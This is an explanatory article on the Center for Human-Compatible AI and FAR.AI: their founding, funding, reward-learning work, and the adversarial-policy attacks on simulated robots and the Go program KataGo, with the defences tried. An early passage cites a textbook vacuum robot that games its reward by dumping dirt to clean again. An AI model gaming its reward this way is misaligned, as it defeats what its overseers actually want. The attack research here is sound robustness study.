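# FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI: founding, joint research and division of work

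## Adam Gleave's doctorate at CHAI and the first adversarial policies, 2016 to 2021

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. FAR.AI is an AI safety nonprofit, also in Berkeley, that Adam Gleave, one of Russell's doctoral students, co-founded in 2022 and runs. People sometimes call FAR.AI a spin-off of CHAI, partly because the two share researchers and some papers are credited to both. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) counts a successful attack on Go-playing programs as CHAI research, and the paper on that attack, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), lists Gleave under both Berkeley and FAR AI.

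### What CHAI set out to do

CHAI started with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (CHAI, 2016). Its goal is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". CHAI argues that the machines AI researchers build to achieve objectives will probably outdo people across a wide range of them, that people cannot predict the solutions these machines will come up with, and that some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. It therefore wants researchers to aim for behaviour they can show to be good for people instead of the capability to achieve arbitrary objectives. The centre also draws on the social sciences, because what is good for people depends on what people are like.

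Much of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The trained agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose its next action. A small error in the reward function can produce a very bad policy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

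In the year CHAI opened, Russell and his co-authors proposed to solve this by leaving the robot uncertain about the goal. They modelled the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ standing for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot therefore does better if it watches, asks and experiments, and the human does better by teaching it.

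In one of their examples, a human makes two items in total, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot could conclude from this only that θ is above one half, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who makes one of each gives up 0.04, but the robot can then infer that the two are worth about the same, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

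The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this assumption is generally a bad one in their game, since a person doing the task as well as possible is often not giving the best lesson. They also proved that the robot can act optimally while tracking only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. These theorems assume that the human and robot coordinate perfectly, which is a strong assumption about the human. Such problems came to be usually called *assistance games*, and for years their applications stayed tiny. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the earlier attempts as small grid worlds with around ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons.

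### Gleave's first line of work: comparing reward functions

Gleave arrived at Berkeley in 2017, after two degrees at Cambridge and most of a year at a hedge fund, according to his CV. Russell advised him until he finished his doctorate in 2022. During the doctorate he belonged to CHAI and held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded CHAI's launch, according to his Foresight Institute biography. His first papers there, in 2018, were about inferring rewards. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the human-robot game paper, co-wrote one of them.

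His thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, has two parts, on reward learning and robustness. Reward learning methods infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to specify the goal by hand. Robustness is how well a system performs in the worst case, especially against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

Reward learning was a core subject at CHAI, but researchers also needed a way to check the reward function a machine had learned. The usual way was to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what the policy did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is slow and can mislead. If the training fails, a good reward may look bad. The test may also miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine learns the order A, C, B. In testing, the agent goes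 to A, as the user wants. If A is out of reach after deployment, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

Their alternative was to measure the distance between two reward functions directly, with no policy trained on either. The obstacle is that two functions can look quite different and still ask for the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, where $\Phi$ puts some number on every state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards: over a long run these additions cancel, apart from one that depends on the starting state. The distance, called EPIC, therefore begins by rewriting each reward function $R$ in a standard form from which such terms drop out,

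$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $a$ is the action taken and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a broad sample of possible steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent reward functions are at distance 0 and exactly opposed ones at distance 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising one reward when the other is the true one, even in an environment with different dynamics, as long as the sample covers the steps that the best policies take.

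They believed EPIC was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes its standard form for needing the value of a learned reward on steps that may never have occurred in the training data, where that value may be badly off. *STARC* (2023), which Gleave co-wrote, proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound". Roughly, a distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst an agent could do. EPIC's guarantee instead scales with the size of the reward function's values, which can be large even when the agent's actions make little difference.

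The work was only partly CHAI's. Gleave began it in 2019 as an intern under Jan Leike at the AI company DeepMind. He published the paper with Leike (by then at OpenAI), Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Russell and Michael Dennis of Berkeley.

### The second line: adversarial policies

Researchers already knew that a little well-chosen noise, invisible to a person, can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and several groups had shown that the same method works on reinforcement learning agents that take images as input. But an attacker can seldom edit what another agent sees. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels in its camera image or make a building disappear. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could make an agent fail only by acting in the environment they share.

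They tested this in four two-player games between simulated robots. In *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout, the kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided the goalie stays near the goal. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a blocker tries to keep a runner from reaching a finish line. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoid robots and one between four-legged "ants", in which a player wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. Each robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

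A team at OpenAI had trained and publicly released the agents under attack, called the victims. Gleave told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that using another team's agents was deliberate, so that nobody could blame the results on bad training. OpenAI's team had used self-play, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself, here randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. One would expect self-play to produce robust agents, since each spends its whole training against something trying to beat it. DeepMind also used self-play to train its Go program, AlphaGo.

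Gleave and his co-authors froze the victim. It no longer learned, much as a company might validate a model and then deploy it unchanged. The attacker could play against it as often as it liked but had no access to the network's weights or internal activity. With the victim fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for one player, and the adversary's policy $\pi_\alpha$ is trained to maximise

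$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right], \qquad a_\alpha^{(t)} \sim \pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s^{(t)}), \quad s^{(t+1)} \sim T_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $s^{(t)}$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_\alpha^{(t)}$ is the adversary's action, and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward $R_\alpha$ comes only at the end of a game, and is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The function $T_\alpha$ gives the next state. It combines the simulator's physics with the victim's policy, so for the adversary, the victim's reactions are part of the environment.

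That sum includes no reward for good goalkeeping itself. A goalie earns the same reward whether it saves a shot or its opponent falls over before shooting, so if making the opponent fall is easier, trial and error will tend to find a way to do it. Self-play gives much less opportunity for this, because each side meets only opponents that resemble earlier versions of its sparring partner, so many possible situations never come up. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victims, since anyone who could wipe his memory and play him at chess repeatedly would probably eventually find a move that made him do something stupid every time.

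Training the adversaries took little computing power. Each trained for 20 million timesteps (single steps of the simulation), less than 3 percent of the 680 to 1,360 million used for the victims. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the best of five adversaries won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalie in *Kick and Defend* behaved similarly and beat most of the kickers more often than the ordinary goalies did. In humanoid sumo, an adversary that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent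 of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack mostly failed in the ant version of sumo.

To test whether the victims lost merely because they had never seen an opponent lying on the floor, Gleave and colleagues also pitted them against a robot that moved at random and one that did not move at all. These robots won less than 1 percent of the time in the sumo games and *You Shall Not Pass*. They won 30 to 50 percent of the time in the shootout, but there a goalie wins whenever the kicker misses. Unfamiliar behavior alone was therefore not enough to beat the victims, and the adversaries had found particular postures that set off particular failures.

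The most telling test was to blind the victim. The experimenters left its network alone and replaced the part of its input that gave the opponent's position with a constant, a typical starting position. These are the blocker's win rates in *You Shall Not Pass*:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

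The blind runner does worse than the sighted runner against an ordinary blocker, but it almost always beats the adversary that the sighted runner loses to. This suggests that the adversary was winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in the way. It also means that the players can't be ranked simply from worse to better, because which runner does better depends on the opponent. Having more information made the sighted network do worse against the adversary, which would never happen to an ideal reasoner.

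The failure among the ants fits the same explanation, though less firmly. The adversary works through the numbers that describe its joints, and an ant has only 15 of these, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But ants also have four legs and a low centre of gravity, and Gleave conceded to Filan that they are harder to make fall over.

Gleave and colleagues tried an obvious defence, training the victim further against the adversary that beat it. The adversary's win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* dropped to around 10 percent, but the runner could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary blockers into the training helped, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, up from a little under half before any retraining. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they got new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, now by lying where the runner would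 trip over them. They found this somewhat encouraging because the retrained runner had to be stopped physically, and they thought that repeating the defence on a larger scale might make agents harder to beat.

"Adversarial Policies" was CHAI work by any ordinary standard. All six authors gave Berkeley as their affiliation, and they published the code on GitHub under CHAI's name. When a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper for 2020, CHAI reported it as its own news in *International Conference on Learning Representations Accepts "Adversarial Policies"* (2019).

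It was less clear how far the result generalized. The paper called its victims state-of-the-art, which was fair for simulated wrestling and football, but Gleave told Filan in December 2020 that the kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". He wanted to try the attack on a system like AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players. He suspected that it would still work against a neural network playing without search, but that a program that also searched several moves ahead would be much harder to beat, because the adversary would have to fool it even when it could see the consequences of its mistake. In 2022, he and his colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program that could play with or without search.

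## How FAR.AI was founded, and whether it was a spin-off, 2021 to 2022

Gleave was already running FAR.AI when he and his colleagues attacked KataGo in 2022. The organisation's earliest known grant, however, funded the work of another researcher, Ethan Perez, a doctoral student at New York University. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for projects on misalignment in language models (roughly, models pursuing something other than what people want from them). Perez was to lead the projects and hire four engineers.

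### From a grant to a corporation

FAR.AI's founding is hard to pin to a single date. According to Gleave's CV, he became chief executive in January 2022, while he was still Russell's student. That month he also stopped working as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, where he had helped direct more than $6 million in grants to charities.

FAR.AI launched publicly in July under its original name, the Fund for Alignment Research, by introducing itself on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work. Its four leaders were Perez, who had just finished his doctorate; Gleave and Scott Emmons, both doctoral students at Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia University. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), FAR.AI dates its "inception" to that month.

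FAR.AI was not yet a separate legal entity. For most of 2022 it was a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, according to FAR.AI's financial disclosures in *We are committed to transparency*. A fiscal sponsor receives donations for a group that has no charitable status and pays the group's bills. This arrangement was inconvenient because FAR.AI existed to hire people. FAR.AI explained in *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement from that summer, that its sponsorship did not allow it to hire employees directly. It could offer only a contractor position, which might become a regular job "once we become an independent entity". It incorporated as a research nonprofit in October 2022.

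Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants that year. The first, in August, was $463,693 over 18 months, again for Perez's projects on language models. The second, in December, was $625,000 for general support. The August grant was to the organisation under its old name, and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* uses the new one. The name therefore probably changed when the organisation incorporated, since the new corporation was FAR.AI, Inc.

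### A technical team as a service

The founders were trying to solve a hiring problem. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to employ them and no process for finding them. A doctoral student, for example, might have a plan that needed two engineers for a year but no way to employ them. The founders had also noticed that many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way into the field.

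FAR.AI proposed to recruit, train and manage its own engineers and assign them to research led by other people. The founders called this "a technical team as a service" in the launch post. FAR.AI offered research engineers contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour. It also wanted freelance writers and designers to help researchers explain their results, in return for pay and either co-authorship or an acknowledgement. Researchers paid nothing at first because FAR.AI covered the cost from its general funds. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and to help them raise the money if necessary.

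The founders expected to support many of the same people as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that already provided research groups with what they called "operations as a service". BERI mostly hired people at its partners' request and worked mainly with whole labs, whereas FAR.AI would choose and manage its own team and work mainly with individual researchers. FAR.AI was also "more opinionated", in that it would favour the research it thought most promising if more researchers wanted help than its staff could handle.

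By the summer of 2022, according to the *Operations Manager* advertisement, FAR.AI had the equivalent of six full-time staff, who supported the research of four "core partners": Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi. The founders were therefore the first to use FAR.AI's service. FAR.AI was also trying out the service with the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. Krueger was an affiliate of CHAI, but CHAI was not a partner.

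Much of the early output came from Perez and his collaborators. They developed a method for training language models on written comments, which convey more information than the usual comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a language model's range of outputs too far, and a common remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In another paper, which FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez* dates to August 2022, they explained why this works by treating the training as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They also launched a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and eventually selected 11 from 99 submissions.

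FAR.AI then moved towards research of its own. By 2023 it was describing its mission in a tax return, reproduced in Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*, as incubating research too resource-intensive for academia and not yet ready for industry to commercialise. Its original rationale had been about researchers who could not hire. In December 2023 FAR.AI reported in *What's New at FAR.AI* that it did most of its work in-house and wished it had more capacity to help others with theirs. The notes to a podcast interview two months earlier, Pour's *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, include an "agency model to support AI safety researchers" among the ideas for impact Gleave mentioned. This sounds much like the service FAR.AI had launched with, so he may have come to see it as something for others to take up.

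The shift was probably less abrupt than it sounds, because FAR.AI had mainly supported its own leaders' research from the start. Once Gleave had finished at Berkeley and FAR.AI was his main job, his research was in-house without any change to FAR.AI's operating model.

### Who founded it

FAR.AI now lists Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, but Berzins was not one of its four leaders at the launch.

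| Person | Position in July 2022 | Known tie to CHAI | FAR.AI's later description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | Recent graduate, New York University | None | "Previously collaborated with FAR.AI" |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Russell's student | Co-founder and CEO |
| Scott Emmons | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Russell's student | "Previously cofounded FAR.AI" |
| Claudia Shi | Doctoral student, Columbia | None | Collaborator |
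| Karl Berzins | Not among the four leaders | None | Co-founder and President |

FAR.AI does not seem to have explained the difference publicly, but part of it arises because the current list covers only the team, and Perez and Emmons have left. Perez joined the AI company Anthropic in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, although he continued to mentor researchers on projects that Open Philanthropy funded through FAR.AI. Emmons later went to Google DeepMind, and FAR.AI still credits him as a co-founder in its profile *Scott Emmons*.

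Berzins's part in the founding is less clear. His FAR.AI profile, *Karl Berzins*, lists his previous job as head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at an Australian robotics and navigation company. In the summer of 2022 FAR.AI was still advertising for the first member of its operations team, and its executives and other staff were sharing that work. He may therefore have joined after the launch and helped to found the corporation rather than the project that preceded it, but this is a guess from the dates. By December 2023 he was chief operating officer.

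It was still unclear in 2022 how much the four were running FAR.AI and how much they were using it. FAR.AI named all four as its leaders in its launch post, but in its *Operations Manager* advertisement it described Emmons, Gleave and Perez as advisers and left out Shi.

Emmons had the most overlapping roles. He led FAR.AI with the others, and its staff supported his research, while he was a doctoral student at CHAI. He gave up his leadership role at FAR.AI while still a student. On an old version of his homepage, he is described as working with CHAI as Russell's student and having "previously cofounded" FAR.AI. He was affiliated with both for a while and then only with CHAI, so he never moved from CHAI to FAR.AI.

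### Testing the word "spin-off"

A spin-off is an organisation formed from an existing one by transferring legal control, money, projects or staff. An organisation started by former students is different, because graduates often start organisations that their university has no claim to.

Neither CHAI nor FAR.AI appears to have called FAR.AI a spin-off. In CHAI's 2023 progress report, which covers the year in which FAR.AI launched and incorporated, Russell and his staff mentioned it as the place where a graduate had found a job, "a new, AI-safety focused research company called FAR.ai". The other three graduates that year had gone to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon and a Berkeley laboratory. FAR.AI was a nonprofit, not a company in the usual sense, and CHAI would be unlikely to describe it so loosely if CHAI had set it up.

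Legal control is the easiest criterion to check. CHAI is part of a University of California laboratory, so control by CHAI would in practice have meant control by the university. FAR.AI's sponsor in 2022 was Players Philanthropy Fund. FAR.AI has since had its own board, and *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists its members as Gleave, Lawrence Chan and Sawyer Bernath. The 2023 tax return already names Chan and Bernath, both unpaid, though they may not have been on the board from the start.

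In its return for 2024, which Siviq publishes as data, FAR.AI reported that it had no related organisation, a category that would include a parent. It also reported that no one outside the board could appoint board members or had to approve the board's decisions. This was two years after the founding, so it does not rule out an earlier arrangement with the university, but there is no sign of one.

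The board does have personal ties to CHAI. Chan was a doctoral student there, according to METR's *Lawrence Chan*, and his FAR.AI profile, *Lawrence Chan*, lists Russell as one of his two advisers, so two of the three directors had been Russell's students. The third, Bernath, ran BERI from 2019 to 2024, according to *Sawyer Bernath*, so the head of the nonprofit with which FAR.AI had compared itself sat on its board. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, is an adviser to FAR.AI. These close relationships would make it easy for the two organisations to cooperate, but the directors sit on the board as individuals, and an adviser has no vote.

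The financial evidence that FAR.AI was a spin-off from CHAI is weak. The three Open Philanthropy grants of 2021 and 2022 came to about $1.51 million, and 59 percent of that was for Perez's projects, which had no obvious connection to CHAI. Tax records compiled by Kindora also show two grants, totaling about $787,000, from Players Philanthropy Fund to the new FAR.AI corporation. Some or all of this was probably money the fund had been holding for FAR.AI as its sponsor. If so, it is the only transfer from anything like a parent organization, and it did not come from CHAI. CHAI and FAR.AI did share a major funder, but so did many other AI safety groups, and this does not show that money passed from CHAI to FAR.AI.

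It is harder to judge from the projects whether FAR.AI was a spin-off. The launch post mentions KataGo as a possible target for FAR.AI's engineers, and that work continued Gleave's research on adversarial policies at CHAI. Another of the first engineering tasks was to write reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback. This matches the software package *imitation*, which Gleave, Emmons, Russell and seven others described in a paper in late 2022. The package contains three algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, three for imitating a demonstrator and one for learning from comparisons. Mohammad Taufeeque, one of the paper's lead authors, is later listed among FAR.AI's technical staff.

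Both organisations worked on *imitation*, with some of the same people, but CHAI kept it. The code is on CHAI's GitHub account, and CHAI counted the paper among Russell's publications for the year. If CHAI had handed the project over to FAR.AI, that would be good evidence for a spin-off. Perez's projects have no comparable link. Tomek Korbak worked on several of them with Perez and Sam Bowman, according to FAR.AI's profile *Tomek Korbak*.

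The connection between CHAI and FAR.AI is most visible in their staff. Gleave went from CHAI to FAR.AI, and at least two of FAR.AI's research engineers, Pedro Freire and Lev McKinney, were students he had advised. He also helped organise CHAI's annual workshop in 2022 and 2023. But he was finishing a doctorate and would have needed a new job anyway, and CHAI does not seem to have sent any employees with him. Only two of FAR.AI's four original leaders came from CHAI. If training them made CHAI the parent of FAR.AI, New York University could also be called a parent, because it trained Perez, whose research attracted the first grant.

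## The attacks on the Go program KataGo, 2022 to 2024

CHAI and FAR.AI collaborated most closely on the attack on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

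David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits KataGo is better than any human.

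### How the attack works

As in the 2019 experiments with simulated robots, the adversary could make only legal moves, and the victim's network stayed fixed while the adversary trained. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, even though these are public.

KataGo had learned by self-play, while the adversary learned from games against KataGo. It trained only on its own moves in those games, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started with random weights, partly so that it would search for weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player.

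The adversary also searched ahead, but an ordinary search would have misled it. A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent will choose moves as it would, which is wrong when the opponent is a different program. The attackers therefore used one rule for the adversary's turns and another for KataGo's. When it is the adversary's turn in position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

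$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored so far after move $c$, and $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability the adversary's network gives that move. $S$ is roughly the number of positions the search has explored beyond a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried. When it is KataGo's turn, the search draws a move from KataGo's own network. The adversary can therefore anticipate KataGo's mistakes and plan for them.

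This method predicts how KataGo would play without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. The attackers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns. That gave better predictions but multiplied the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the first method for training.

A random network still loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's developers had released networks from its whole training history, so the attackers trained the adversary first against an early, weak one and moved it on to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games. Later in training, they also gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

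### From the passing trick to the cyclic attack

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's best network without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for empty space that still had enemy stones in it, so the adversary won with the points from its corner.

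Some people objected that this was a quirk of the rules. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, so perhaps KataGo was only passing when a human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attack stopped working when KataGo used as few as 32 visits.

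The attackers then wrote a fix that prohibited KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory the opponent could never take from it, as determined by an exact algorithm instead of the network. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The fix could also hurt KataGo's play, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who may not pass has to make that move.

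When the researchers repeated the attack on the fixed KataGo, the new adversary used a completely different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game they analysed. For most of that time, KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until the very last move.

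Wu suggested that information travels around the ring inside the network, which cannot detect when the information returns to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested the ring's effect by changing one or two stones to break it, without changing the best moves or the likely winner. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This shows that the ring itself causes the error, but not that repeated counting is the reason.

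The cyclic adversary won these shares of its games against KataGo without the passing fix, while using only 600 visits itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures could be off by ten points or more, because they come from only 50 games each. Even so, KataGo probably lost most of its games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Gleave's 2020 guess about the value of search was right for the passing trick, but search helped only somewhat against the cyclic attack. The attackers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at its last chance to win. When they gave it a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all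 five.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This was much more than the passing trick needed, but an earlier version trained with 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The amount matters because an attacker with enough computing power could train a better Go player without exposing any weakness in KataGo.

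KataGo can beat the best professionals, but it loses to an adversarial program that beginners can beat. One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked as a novice.

Humans can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several leading Go programs, so the weakness is not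 limited to KataGo.

### Who deserves the credit

The paper has eleven authors. Five gave FAR AI as an affiliation and five gave Berkeley, with Gleave counted in both. Tony Wang was at MIT, and Viktor Pogrebniak, who programmed the curriculum of stronger victims, gave no affiliation.

According to the contribution statement, FAR.AI's staff and Wang did most of the hands-on work. Wang invented the search method that needed less computation and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project, wrote the core of the paper and suggested the curriculum. Tom Tseng of FAR.AI trained adversaries against the fixed KataGo and ran many of the evaluations, and his colleague Nora Belrose programmed the fix. Pelrine, also at FAR.AI, analysed the games. Joseph Miller, another member of FAR.AI's staff, built the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, which is on FAR.AI's domain.

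The idea for the project came from Berkeley, where Michael Dennis, a CHAI doctoral student who had also worked on the 2019 paper, devised a board position that KataGo handled badly. The paper includes a position of this kind, probably his. Black can always win it by connecting its groups, which is easy for a person, but KataGo loses 40 percent of the time as Black when playing itself. Dennis also contributed ideas for the search, and Yawen Duan of Berkeley ran some of the first experiments. Russell and his Berkeley colleague Sergey Levine gave guidance and general feedback.

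Russell and his staff had some reason to count the result as CHAI research, since Gleave was still a student there for much of 2022 and CHAI people started and advised the project. But that description leaves out FAR.AI, which employed several of the people who did the work. It would be more accurate to call it joint research by FAR.AI, CHAI and an MIT student.

FAR.AI continued the research without CHAI. The follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), has five authors, none of them from Berkeley. Four had worked on the first paper. FAR.AI employed Tseng, Euan McLean and Gleave, and paid for their work from its unrestricted funds. Of the two organisations' shared research, this comes closest to a project moving from CHAI to FAR.AI. But it moved because Gleave and his collaborators kept working on it, and there is no sign that CHAI handed it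 over.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Wu began defending KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, after the team told him about it. He picked cyclic positions by hand and started about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo that used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, using about half the compute of its original training. It won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

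Wu kept adding positions to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues tested how well this worked. Against the network of December 2023, they found a new attack that did not need a ring. KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones and then tries to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. A group that had looked dead survives, and KataGo loses. This "gift attack" won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from it to the training in February 2024, and it then won none of 200 games against the network of May 2024. But another cyclic adversary beat that network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

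Wu's defence used a small number of hand-picked positions, so more training against more attacks might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues tried this by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games and played itself in the rest. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original, undefended network beat the final one in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

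Their third defence was a different kind of neural network. Leading Go programs had used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods of points and combine the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones, and a commenter on the team's forum post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, also suspected convolutions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate all parts of the board at once. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. But the original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78 percent at 65,536. Convolutions are probably not the main cause, then. Tseng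 and colleagues suspected self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn what a ring is, but they did not test this explanation directly.

It is unclear whether KataGo's newest networks are safer. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because their modified software could not run them without more engineering. KataGo has since switched to transformers for its strongest network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play in 2026 and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one seems to have published an attack on these networks. The 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that a transformer alone would protect them, but KataGo's developers may have combined one with years of training on cyclic positions, which the experiment did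 not test.

### The lessons CHAI and FAR.AI drew

Russell and his staff thought the attack illustrated a general problem with deep learning. Nobody designs the principles by which a trained network works, so nobody can explain what it will do in an unusual situation. They concluded that people must be able to prove that an AI system will work in both expected and unexpected situations, because it is not enough for the system to seem to work.

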